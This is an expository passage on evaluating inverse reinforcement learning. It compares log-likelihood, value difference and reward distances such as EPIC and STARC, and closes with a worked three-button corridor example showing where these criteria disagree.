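The Transformer and the LSTM are neural networks that take the earlier steps of a voyage into account, and Vaidheeswaran and colleagues attribute their lead in log-likelihood to this history. Choosing by log-likelihood alone would mean discarding every reward model in the study. The reward model with the best score was unreliable for training a new agent.

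The rewards ranked differently again when judged on whole routes. The linear reward had the worst log-likelihood but produced the most realistic routes, while the plain neural reward and the version with vessel codes produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. Small errors at each step can accumulate over a voyage, and a score based on single steps in recorded states does not measure this.

A difference in log-likelihood between two reward models may not come from their rewards. Kim and colleagues' new method assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, depending on the situation. On the road-crossing task, its log-likelihood was −1.58, compared with −15.67 for standard AIRL, but the two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75. Rewards from separate training runs of the same method correlated only slightly better, at 0.80 for the new method and about 0.85 for AIRL. This suggests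 that most of the improvement came from the model of planning, although neither reward could be compared with a true one.

Rewards that share a soft-optimal policy give held-out demonstrations exactly the same likelihood, because each recorded action has the same probability under all of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in a given environment, such rewards differ only by potential shaping, except in situations that never occur. Their version of shaping averages the next state's potential over that environment's dynamics.

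### Rare states and costly mistakes

Ratia and colleagues rewrite the log-likelihood as a sum over states:

LL = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π_D(a | s) log π(a | s)

The weight μ(s) is the share of recorded steps that the demonstrator spent in state s. A state that makes up one step in a thousand has a weight of 0.001, no matter how serious a mistake there would be.

One of their tests is a grid with a slightly better reward in one corner. To reach it, the agent must walk along a narrow passage without falling into a pit. Suppose one square of such a passage accounts for a thousandth of the recorded steps, and the demonstrator always takes the safe action there. A model that gives the safe action a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.99 loses 0.001 × log 99 = 0.0046 in average log-likelihood. Another model might act sensibly everywhere but give a probability of 0.90 to actions that the demonstrator takes 95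 per cent of the time. It loses 0.017, more than three times as much. If the demonstrator never falls in, there are also no recordings from inside the pit, so what a model would do there does not affect the score.

In the actual test, the method that maximised likelihood did best, earning 0.987 against the demonstrator's 0.996. The two rival methods earned slightly less. Their losses came mainly from runs in which the learned policy fell into the pit from some states or did not take the fastest way out. Maximising likelihood therefore does not rule out a fatal error, though it does not make one likely. A reward model also has an advantage over a clone in rare states, because an action can be computed from the reward and the dynamics without a demonstration of it.

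Ratia and colleagues' sailing test shows how much a few mistakes can lower a policy's return. The boat has to reach a goal quickly in changing wind, and the true reward gives sailing into the wind a weight of −100,000, compared with −1 to −4 for the other features. Two of the learned policies each agreed with the demonstrator in 93.91 per cent of states. One had a return of −11.76, the same as the demonstrator's, and the other had −416.44. Ratia and colleagues traced most such losses to a small number of moves into the wind. Ignoring discounting, one such move in about 250 voyages would account for the difference.

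This result is compatible with the bound on return, because G is at least 100,000 here and the loss is less than half a per cent of G. A divergence of 0.00003 would allow such a loss. When some outcomes are catastrophic, the bound is reassuring only if the model's score is extremely good.

### Directions in which the score is flat

Likelihood can also pin down some parts of a reward much better than others. Take a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and suppose that the demonstrator really is soft-optimal for the weights θ*. For weights θ close to θ*, the expected loss in log-likelihood per trajectory is

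KL ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the curvature matrix, which measures how quickly the loss grows as the weights move in each direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that its entries depend on how much each available action changes the future total of each feature. If a feature's total is the same whatever the driver does, changing the feature's weight does not change the policy, so the curvature in that direction is zero.

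For example, a driver chooses once between an open road and a slow one. The first feature is 1 on the open road and 0 on the slow one, with a true weight of 1, so the driver takes the open road 73 per cent of the time. The curvature for this weight is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197, so an error of 0.2 in the weight lowers the expected log-likelihood of held-out choices by about ½ × 0.197 × 0.04 = 0.004. The second feature is daylight, which is the same on both roads. Its curvature is therefore zero, and even an error of 1,000 in its weight leaves the likelihood unchanged. The error would matter a great deal if one road went through a tunnel, because the roads would then differ in daylight.

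Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions with zero curvature are the same at every value of the weights and are exactly those that leave the distribution of trajectories unchanged. The score therefore stays constant however far the weights move from their true values along these directions.

Their statistical results treat imitation and reward recovery separately. The method they analyse matches feature totals, which is the same as maximising likelihood when the dynamics are deterministic or the data are unlimited. In the first result, the excess KL of the learned policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. In the second, the squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but this error is measured with H, so mistakes in flat directions count for little or nothing. If the demonstrator is not soft-optimal for any reward in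 the class, both results refer to the best-fitting weights instead of the true ones.

A numerical case shows how different the two errors can be. With ten weights, 250 demonstrations and deterministic dynamics, the standard large-sample formula gives an average KL of about 10 / (2 × 250) = 0.02, the same value as in the earlier example, where the returns differed by at most a tenth of G. The typical weight error in a direction with curvature λ is 1/√(250λ), which is 0.14 for λ = 0.2 but 2 for λ = 0.001. An error of 2 could easily reverse the sign of a weight whose true value is 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in this deterministic case, no method can make the curvature-weighted error shrink faster than 1/n.

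More demonstrations of the same kind only slowly reduce the error in a direction where the likelihood is nearly flat, and don't reduce it at all if the likelihood is completely flat. Demonstrations from another environment can help if the demonstrator's choices there depend on the missing weight. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing such environments.

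## Recovering the reward: what counts as the same reward

The difference between the recovered reward and the true one is a poor measure of recovery. As Arora and Doshi objected, it can be large when the rewards differ only by a harmless rescaling. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that it can also be misleadingly small. A reward scaled down to a millionth of its size is numerically very close to its own negative, yet the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

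A sensible measure must therefore start from a decision about which rewards count as the same.

### Scaling, shaping and constants

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the order of the policies stays the same. Potential shaping takes a little more work. With a potential Φ(s) for each state, the shaped reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

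Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the additions to the return are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. The sum is therefore γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task without an end, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, as long as the potential is bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

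For example, suppose the driver behind the lorry always ends the three-step journey at the same exit, which has a potential of 0. The place behind the lorry has a potential of 1 and the open road has 2. With γ = 0.9, shaping changes the rewards for overtaking from 0, 1, 1 to 0.8, 0.8, −1, and the rewards for staying from 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 to 0.4, 0.4, −0.5. The return for overtaking falls from 1.71 to 0.71 and the return for staying from 1.355 to 0.355. Both fall by 1, the potential of the starting place. If the journeys ended in places with different potentials, the difference in γᵀΦ(s_T) could reverse the choice.

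Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping, with the same potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. For γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each step. This doesn't change which policy is optimal in a task without an end, but if the driver can choose when to finish, a bonus of 1 per step is an incentive to take longer.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if scaling and shaping turn one into the other:

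r_B(s, a, s′) = λ r_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. Gleave and colleagues also cite a converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. For any added term other than shaping, there are some reward and some dynamics for which adding the term leaves none of the original optimal policies optimal.

The converse is stated only "for some reward", and particular pairs of rewards can agree everywhere without being equivalent in this sense. Skalse and colleagues construct such a pair, in which only one action in one state earns any reward. The first reward function gives 1 if the action leaves the agent in the same state and a small amount if it moves the agent to a certain other state. The second swaps the two amounts. Wherever the action can have either result, both reward functions rank policies by how often and how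 early the policies take that action.

### One environment or every environment

If the reward will be used in only one environment, and its dynamics are known, more differences between reward functions become harmless. Suppose that pulling out on a quiet road forces the car behind to brake one time in ten. One reward function gives −10 when the car behind brakes and 0 otherwise, and another gives −1 for pulling out, whether or not the car behind brakes. Pulling out therefore earns −1 on average under either function, so every policy has the same expected return under both. On a busy road, where the car behind has to brake half the time, the averages are −5 and −1, and the two functions may have different optimal policies.

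Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same. Rewards for transitions that cannot happen can take any value, because they have no weight in the average. Their work builds on an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate, which states that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution.

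Having the same optimal policy is a much weaker condition than having the same order. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that C is better than B. The learner still goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the learner goes to C, the worst of the three.

What "recovery" should mean depends on what the reward is for:

| Use of the recovered reward | Differences that do no harm |
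|---|---|
| Finding the best policy in one known environment | Any that leave that environment's optimal policies unchanged |
| Ranking all policies in one known environment | Scaling, shaping and redistribution under its dynamics |
| Finding the best policy in environments not yet known | Scaling and shaping |
| Predicting a soft-optimal demonstrator in environments not yet known | Shaping |

Scaling is missing from the last row because it changes how often a soft-optimal demonstrator makes mistakes. In the first two rows, the relevant dynamics are those of the environment where someone will use the reward, which may not be where the demonstrations took place.

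### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), for cases where the future environment is unknown. It compares two reward functions without training a policy on either.

The first step removes any shaping by converting each reward to a canonical form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ]

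A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently of each other. The experimenter chooses the distributions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts a constant. Shaping that lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s) also lowers their average by Φ(s), so subtracting the average cancels the change. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. The formula does not use the dynamics, so the averages include steps that may be impossible.

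A version of the lorry example with two places and four possible steps shows the result. The average reward is 0.25 for steps that start behind the lorry, 0.5 for steps that start on the open road, and 0.375 overall. The canonical value for staying behind the lorry is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.375 ≈ 0.14.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
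| Pull out | 0 | 0.8 | −0.14 |
| Stay on the open road | 1 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Drop back behind the lorry | 0 | −1.1 | −0.61 |

The second step removes scale. It computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it to the Pearson distance:

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

D is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The next table compares EPIC with two simpler measures on the same four steps, all weighted equally. One is the error up to a constant, which is the root-mean-square difference between the rewards after adding the constant that minimizes it. The other is the plain correlation between the rewards.

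| Recovered reward | Error up to a constant | Plain correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the true reward | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The shaped reward | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| True, except 0.7 for following the lorry | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| True, except −100 for following the lorry | 43.5 | −0.16 | 0.68 |

Of the four rewards, the one that gives 0.7 for following the lorry has the lowest error up to a constant, and it is the only one that makes the driver keep following the lorry on the three-step road. Plain correlation corrects for scale but not for shaping. Either measure can still be adequate when the form of the reward rules out the differences that measure mishandles, as when a method fits a few weights to features that cannot express a shaping term.

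EPIC gives a distance of 0.68 to the reward with −100, which had an expected value difference of zero on that road, but only 0.12 to the reward with 0.7, whose expected value difference was 0.355. A small distance does not guarantee the right action when the alternatives are nearly equal in value.

Gleave and colleagues also tested two alternatives of their own. The first correlates the returns that two rewards give over whole episodes. Shaping doesn't affect this correlation if every episode starts and ends in the same states, but it does if the starting states are random. In a task where a point moves along a line towards the origin, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The second method searches for the equivalent version of one reward that is closest to the other. It gave 0.58 in the same task because the search didn't reach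 the best match.

EPIC is also fast. A rough version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, designers of a benchmark whose true reward is hard to evaluate can fit an easier stand-in once and compare recovered rewards with that. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a recovered reward at distance 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

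When neither the true reward nor a stand-in is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the rewards that different methods recover, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. Such agreement is weaker evidence, since methods that share assumptions can make the same mistake.

### Path, Cliff and Mirage

Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC with two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid, called Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, which goes along the middle row. Someone who tested behaviour on this grid could therefore wrongly conclude that the rewards are equivalent. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policy for Cliff goes along the top row instead, where the penalty is 1 but there is no risk of slipping into a cliff, where the penalty is 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about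 0.85. Two other rewards on the grid, Sparse and Dense, look quite different but are equivalent, and their distance is 0.

Any such figure depends on the coverage distribution, which determines how much each step counts in the correlation. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to exploit this. In their maze, a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using steps from three sources:

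| Source of the steps | EPIC distance of Mirage from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| A policy trained on the true reward | 0.00005 |
| A mixture that switches between the two | 0.397 |

With steps from the trained policy alone, Mirage's estimated distance from the true reward was as low as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. With random actions, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of the four rewards that Gleave and colleagues had learned from data. Random actions seldom lead around the wall, and the trained policy goes straight to the goal, so neither often comes near the false attraction. The mixture of the two often gets past the wall and then wanders, which can bring it near the false attraction. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

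Each learned reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three sources, and the rewards' ranking did not change. An extreme choice of source can still distort the distance. When Gleave and colleagues took steps only from a tiny square that did not contain the goal, the distance of their best learned reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705 and its ranking fell. EPIC distances are therefore comparable only if they use the same coverage, and researchers who report one should state where the steps came from. Demonstrations alone are a poor source because they leave out the states in which a recovered reward is most likely to be wrong.

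### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough EPIC distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for the rewards r_A and r_B, and let J_A be the return under r_A. Then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖r_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖r_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of the reward over the coverage distribution. K allows for gaps in coverage. If one of the policies takes some step up to 50 times as often as that step occurs in the coverage distribution, K is 50. The bound applies under any dynamics, including those of untested environments, as long as K is finite.

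The constant 16 comes from the proof:

1. After rescaling both canonical rewards to size 1, the average difference between them per step is at most 2D.
2. A policy meets each step at most K times as often as the coverage distribution does. Its discounted returns under the two rescaled rewards therefore differ by at most 2KD / (1 − γ).
3. Comparing two policies uses this limit twice, which gives 4KD / (1 − γ).
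4. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the result by the size of the canonical reward. This is a sum of four terms, none larger than the original reward, so its size is at most 4‖r_A‖.

The guarantee is loose. On a 3 by 3 grid with five actions, uniform coverage ensures only that K is at most 9 × 9 × 5 = 405. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then 648,000 ‖r_A‖ D. No policy on such a grid can lose more than about 4,000 ‖r_A‖, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.006, and the distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27. The bound is mainly useful in theory, because it shows that the loss must go to zero as the distance does.

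Skalse and colleagues point out that some of the theory holds only if the canonical form and the correlation use the same distribution, with states drawn independently. But Gleave and colleagues allow the two distributions to differ, and use different ones in their grid example.

### The STARC criticism and repair

Skalse and colleagues' main objection is that the bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity. ‖r_A‖ includes rewards for steps that cannot happen in the environment, or that make no difference there. They argue that the loss should be judged against the gap between the best and worst policies, because that is all there is to win or lose. They call a distance d sound in a given environment if some constant U satisfies

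J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_A − min J_A) · d(r_A, r_B)

for every pair of rewards and every pair of policies in which π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under r_B. They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment.

The proof takes a reward and its exact negative and adds the same large term to both. This term is made up of rewards that make no difference in the environment, such as those for impossible steps. The best policy for one reward is still the worst for the other, but their correlation now depends mostly on the shared term. If that term is ten times the size of the original reward and uncorrelated with it, the correlation ρ is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98 and the EPIC distance is only 0.1. If it is a hundred times the size, the distance is 0.01.

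A large EPIC distance is not conclusive either. Skalse and colleagues' pair of rewards for a single action has a positive distance but ranks policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted, more generally, that no distance between rewards can guarantee a loss in every environment, because in some environments all policies earn the same return.

The repair is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, which take the dynamics into account. One version uses this canonical form:

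c(r)(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s)

S′ is now a next state drawn from the environment's actual dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. The result is how much higher the expected return is from taking action a in state s than from following the fixed policy there. Rewards for impossible transitions no longer affect the result, and neither does any redistribution of reward between possible next states. The last steps are to divide each canonical reward by its size and measure the distance between the two.

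Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that every STARC distance is sound and has a lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has a large relative loss. Any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance only by constant factors. In the braking example, the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero on the quiet road but can be positive on the busy one.

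A STARC distance also did better than EPIC in a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Its correlation with the actual loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. How the sizes and distances were measured mattered more. In one case, changing these measures while keeping EPIC's canonical form reduced the correlation to 0.052.

Sample-based estimates of the distance between rewards can be poor in larger environments. In a simulation of a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, although the correct value is 0. They estimated 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order was right, but noise had inflated the smaller estimate too much for it to be evidence of a wrong reward.

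Much of EPIC still holds despite the criticism. Scaling and shaping do not affect the distance, and with full coverage a distance of zero means that two rewards are equivalent in every environment. Skalse and colleagues extend its regret bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, with one constant for all dynamics. Under STARC, however, two rewards at distance zero in one environment may conflict in another.

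Measuring the loss against the size of the whole reward can also be reasonable. Suppose the true reward gives −1,000 for a collision and a few points for comfort. A recovered reward with the comfort points reversed may have only a small EPIC distance from the true one. In an environment where collisions are impossible, that reversal is a serious error, as Skalse and colleagues argue. But someone who plans to use the reward on many different roads may still care most that the weight on collisions is right. It is sensible to report EPIC with broad coverage for unknown environments, and a STARC distance for each environment whose dynamics are known.

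### Correlation on visited and unvisited states

A single score for the whole reward can hide where the errors are. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports correlation separately for states that a demonstrator visited and states that it did not.

They deal with shaping by choosing one reward from each family. If π is the demonstrator's soft-optimal policy, the rewards that produce it in the source environment are exactly those of the form

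r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

V can be any function of the state, and setting it to zero gives the myopic reward that reproduces a cloned policy. To select a single V, Tran and colleagues require the rewards in each state, averaged over actions with fixed weights, to equal a known value. They then compute the selected reward's correlation with the true reward under the same normalisation. Their theory assumes the true reward meets this requirement. If it does not, the selected reward is still correct for the source environment but may be wrong under other dynamics, because the average E[V(s′)] depends on the source dynamics.

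Their method learns from many demonstrators who act in the same environment but have different rewards. It assumes that each demonstrator's choices combine a few patterns that all of them share, so recordings of some demonstrators can fill gaps in the recordings of others. An unvisited state in their test is one that only other demonstrators visited, so the scores do not cover states that nobody reached. With 128 demonstrators and 500 decisions from each, the correlations on unvisited states were:

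| Method | Highway driving | Navigation through four rooms | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues' pooled method | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Sorting demonstrators into four types | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Separate fit for each demonstrator (GenPQR) | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Pooling was most useful in the recommender system, where simulated users tire of topics they have seen too often and so leave many states unvisited. On the highway, separate fits came close to the pooled method once each demonstrator had supplied 10,000 decisions, but a gap remained even then in the other two domains.

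Even a reward with the best of these correlations could still contain consequential errors. The Path and Cliff rewards have a correlation of about 0.85 in canonical form, yet they require different routes on a slippery floor. That figure is only roughly comparable with the correlations above, because the normalisation and coverage differ.

Tran and colleagues also tested policies that have to enter unvisited states. They changed the recommender to suppress each user's favourite genre, and computed new policies from the recovered rewards. With separately fitted GenPQR rewards, a policy's normalised return fell by 17.6 percentage points for every additional 10 per cent of time it spent in states its demonstrator had not visited. With the pooled rewards, there was no detectable fall.

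## A small decision problem on which the criteria disagree

A person stands in a corridor with three buttons. Button 1 opens room A, button 2 opens room B and button 3 opens room C. The person presses one button and enters the room, and the task ends. The true reward is 2 for room A, 1 for room B and 0 for room C, whichever button opened it. Because there are no later steps, the Q value of each button is the reward for the room it opens.

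The demonstrator is soft-optimal at temperature 1. The temperature is a number that divides the rewards before they enter the exponential, so a higher temperature means more random choices. Here e² = 7.389, e¹ = 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities of choosing A, B and C:

0.665, 0.245 and 0.090

The logarithm of each probability is the room's value minus log 11.107, or 2.408. If the held-out recordings match these probabilities, the true reward's average log-likelihood per choice is

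0.665 × (−0.408) + 0.245 × (−1.408) + 0.090 × (−2.408) = −0.832

No model can do better than this on average. The value difference is the gap between the best possible return, which is 2, and the return of the induced policy, which always presses the button with the highest recovered reward.

### B and C swapped

The swapped reward is a numerical version of the earlier example from Gleave and colleagues, in which the learner infers the order A, C, B instead of A, B, C. It assigns 2 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C. The policy it induces presses button 1 and earns 2, so the value difference is 2 − 2 = 0.

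The log-likelihood does register the error:

0.665 × (−0.408) + 0.245 × (−2.408) + 0.090 × (−1.408) = −0.987

The swapped reward gives each choice of B a log-probability 1 lower than the true reward does, and each choice of C a log-probability 1 higher. The gap of 0.155 is therefore 0.245 − 0.090. In a finite sample, the gap is the number of times the demonstrator chooses B minus the number of times it chooses C, divided by the total number of choices. With ten held-out choices, C comes up at least as often as B in about 27 per cent of samples, so the true reward scores no higher than the swapped one. With a hundred choices, this happens in less than 1 per cent of samples.

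The gap also depends on how noisy the demonstrator is. Suppose the learner knows the temperature. At temperature 10, the demonstrator chooses almost at random, and the loss from the swap is only 0.003 per choice. At temperature 0.2, the demonstrator nearly always picks A, and the loss is 0.033. A demonstrator who never made a mistake would never enter B or C, so the recordings would contain no information about their order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove more generally that if the policy varies continuously with the reward, as a soft-optimal policy does, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders.

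Suppose someone closes room A and disconnects its button. An agent that maximises the swapped reward will choose C, which is worth 0, although B is worth 1. The loss is 1, the largest possible with the two remaining rooms.

### Values attached to the buttons

Another learner gets all three numbers right but attaches them to the buttons. Pressing button 1 is worth 2, pressing button 2 is worth 1 and pressing button 3 is worth 0, wherever the buttons lead. In the original corridor, this reward gives every press the same number as the true reward, so its value difference is 0 and its log-likelihood is −0.832. More recordings from the same corridor would not change either comparison.

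An electrician then swaps the wires for A and C, so that button 1 opens C and button 3 opens A. The button reward still favours button 1, so its policy enters room C and earns 0 when it could have earned 2, a loss of 2.

The two rewards differ only on combinations that never occur in the original corridor, such as button 1 opening room C. This is an extreme case of S′-redistribution, because each button has only one possible result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy, which in a single choice is the same as a soft-optimal one, leaves such differences undetermined. The STARC distance between the button reward and the true one is 0 in the original corridor. After the rewiring, the true values of the three presses are 0, 1 and 2, the reverse of what the button reward gives them, and the distance is 1,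 the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale.

The button reward would be correct for a demonstrator who cared only about reaching the nearest button. That demonstrator could produce exactly the same recordings, and would go on pressing button 1 after the rewiring. Choosing between the two explanations requires either an assumption or evidence from outside the original corridor.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward depended only on the state. When their method could assign rewards to actions as well as states, a policy trained on the learned reward did only slightly better than random choice under new dynamics. When they restricted the reward to states, the method recovered the true reward, and the resulting policy was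 optimal under the new dynamics too. In the corridor, the equivalent restriction lets the reward depend only on the room. This rules out the button reward, so it would give the wrong answer for the person who wants the nearest button.

### A cloned policy

A cloned policy copies the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for the three buttons and has no reward. Its log-likelihood is −0.832, the same as the true reward's. If the policy always takes its most probable action, its value difference is also 0, but after the rewiring it presses button 1 and loses 2.

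The button reward is this clone's myopic reward plus a constant. The logarithms of the clone's probabilities are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, and adding 2.408 to each gives 2, 1 and 0. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over myopic rewards. A method that appears to learn a reward may therefore be learning a clone if its rewards are flexible enough.

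If the clone samples its actions instead, it earns 2 × 0.665 + 0.245 = 1.575 on average in the original corridor, the same as the demonstrator. After the rewiring it earns 0.245 + 2 × 0.090 = 0.425, while a demonstrator who knows about the change still earns 1.575.

Closing room A does less harm. The engineer can remove button 1 from the clone's options and rescale the other two probabilities, which gives B a probability of 0.245 / 0.335 = 0.73. The demonstrator would choose B equally often. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel behaviour models, recommends masking unavailable actions in this way. It also advises against using cloned policies for welfare analysis, because they do not recover a reward. To infer values from this clone's probabilities, an analyst would first have to decide whether the values belonged to the buttons or to the rooms.

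### The true values times ten

The last recovered reward assigns 20 to A, 10 to B and 0 to C. This keeps the rooms in the right order, so its value difference is 0 in the original corridor and remains 0 after either the closure or the rewiring.

At temperature 1, however, it makes the demonstrator look almost infallible. It gives A a probability of 99.995 per cent, B about 1 in 22,000 and C about 1 in 500 million. The logarithms are very close to 0, −10 and −20, so the average log-likelihood is

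0.665 × 0 + 0.245 × (−10) + 0.090 × (−20) = −4.25

An engineer who wants the best room can use this reward safely, but a forecaster who kept the temperature at 1 would score below −1.10, the score from guessing uniformly among the three buttons.

This error can easily arise in practice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a soft-optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by the temperature. A learner who assumes a temperature of 10 when the demonstrator acts at 1 will therefore recover the tenfold reward. Skalse and Abate note that assuming the wrong temperature never changes how the reward ranks policies.

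The experimenter can also fix the score by fitting the temperature along with the reward. At temperature 10, the tenfold reward matches the demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly and scores −0.832. The swapped reward improves only to −0.961, at a temperature of about 1.47. Log-likelihood now ranks the tenfold reward above the swapped one, as an engineer would want, but the button reward still ties with the true one.

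### Distance over all nine combinations

A direct comparison of rewards can include button-room pairs that the original wiring rules out. The calculation below weights all nine pairs of three buttons and three rooms equally and uses the Pearson distance D. Because the task ends after one press, the only harmless shaping adds the same constant to every pair, which does not change the correlation.

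Every reward except the tenfold one averages 1 over the nine pairs. For each button, the true reward's deviations from this average are 1, 0 and −1 in rooms A, B and C. Their squares add up to 2 per button, or 6 in all.

The swapped reward's deviations are 1, −1 and 0 for each button. Their products with the true reward's deviations sum to 1 per button and 3 in all. The correlation is 3/6 = 0.5, so D = √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5.

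The button reward has a deviation of 1 for button 1, 0 for button 2 and −1 for button 3 in all three rooms. For each button, the products of these deviations and the true reward's deviations add up to zero across the rooms, so the correlation is 0 and the distance is D = √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The tenfold reward has a correlation of 1 with the true reward, so its distance is 0.

The result depends on coverage, as it does with Mirage. If the experimenter uses only the three pairs that occur in the original corridor, the button reward's distance falls to 0. Weighting those three pairs by how often the demonstrator chooses them also reduces the swapped reward's distance, from 0.5 to 0.35, because B and C then count for less.

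### The results together

| Recovered reward or policy | Value difference | Held-out log-likelihood | Loss if room A closes | Loss if the buttons for A and C are exchanged | Pearson distance over nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −0.832 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C swapped | 0 | −0.987 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Values attached to buttons | 0 | −0.832 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| True values times ten | 0 | −4.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
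| Cloned policy | 0 | −0.832 | 0 | 2 | no reward |

The value difference and log-likelihood columns come from the original corridor, and neither measure separates the four imperfect results correctly. All four pass on value difference. The tenfold reward has by far the worst log-likelihood score, yet it is the only one of the four that still works under both changes. The button reward and the clone have perfect log-likelihood scores but lose the most after the rewiring.

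No measure that uses only the presses possible in the original corridor can distinguish the true reward from the button reward, because both give the same number to every such press. The Pearson distance separates them because the experimenter knows the true reward for six combinations that never occur there. Even so, a single number cannot show which change will do harm. For example, the button reward has the largest distance in the table but loses nothing when room A closes.

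*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity that help sort these cases. Representational ambiguity includes the choice of units, such as dollars or cents. Amin and Singh remove it by rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1, which turns both the true reward and the tenfold one into 1, 0.5 and 0. Experimental ambiguity arises when the observed behaviour fits several rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and observing the demonstrator in more environments can reduce it. The swapped reward is an example when the demonstrator always chooses the best room. The button reward falls outside their setting because they attach rewards only to states, but resolving it also requires a second environment.

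The test environment must be one where the button reward and the true reward predict different behaviour. With room A closed, the demonstrator chooses B 73 per cent of the time, as the button reward predicts, so recordings made there would not show that the button reward is wrong. After the rewiring, the demonstrator presses button 3 with a probability of 0.665, while the button reward predicts 0.090. The log-likelihood in the rewired environment is −1.98 for the button reward and −0.832 for the true reward.

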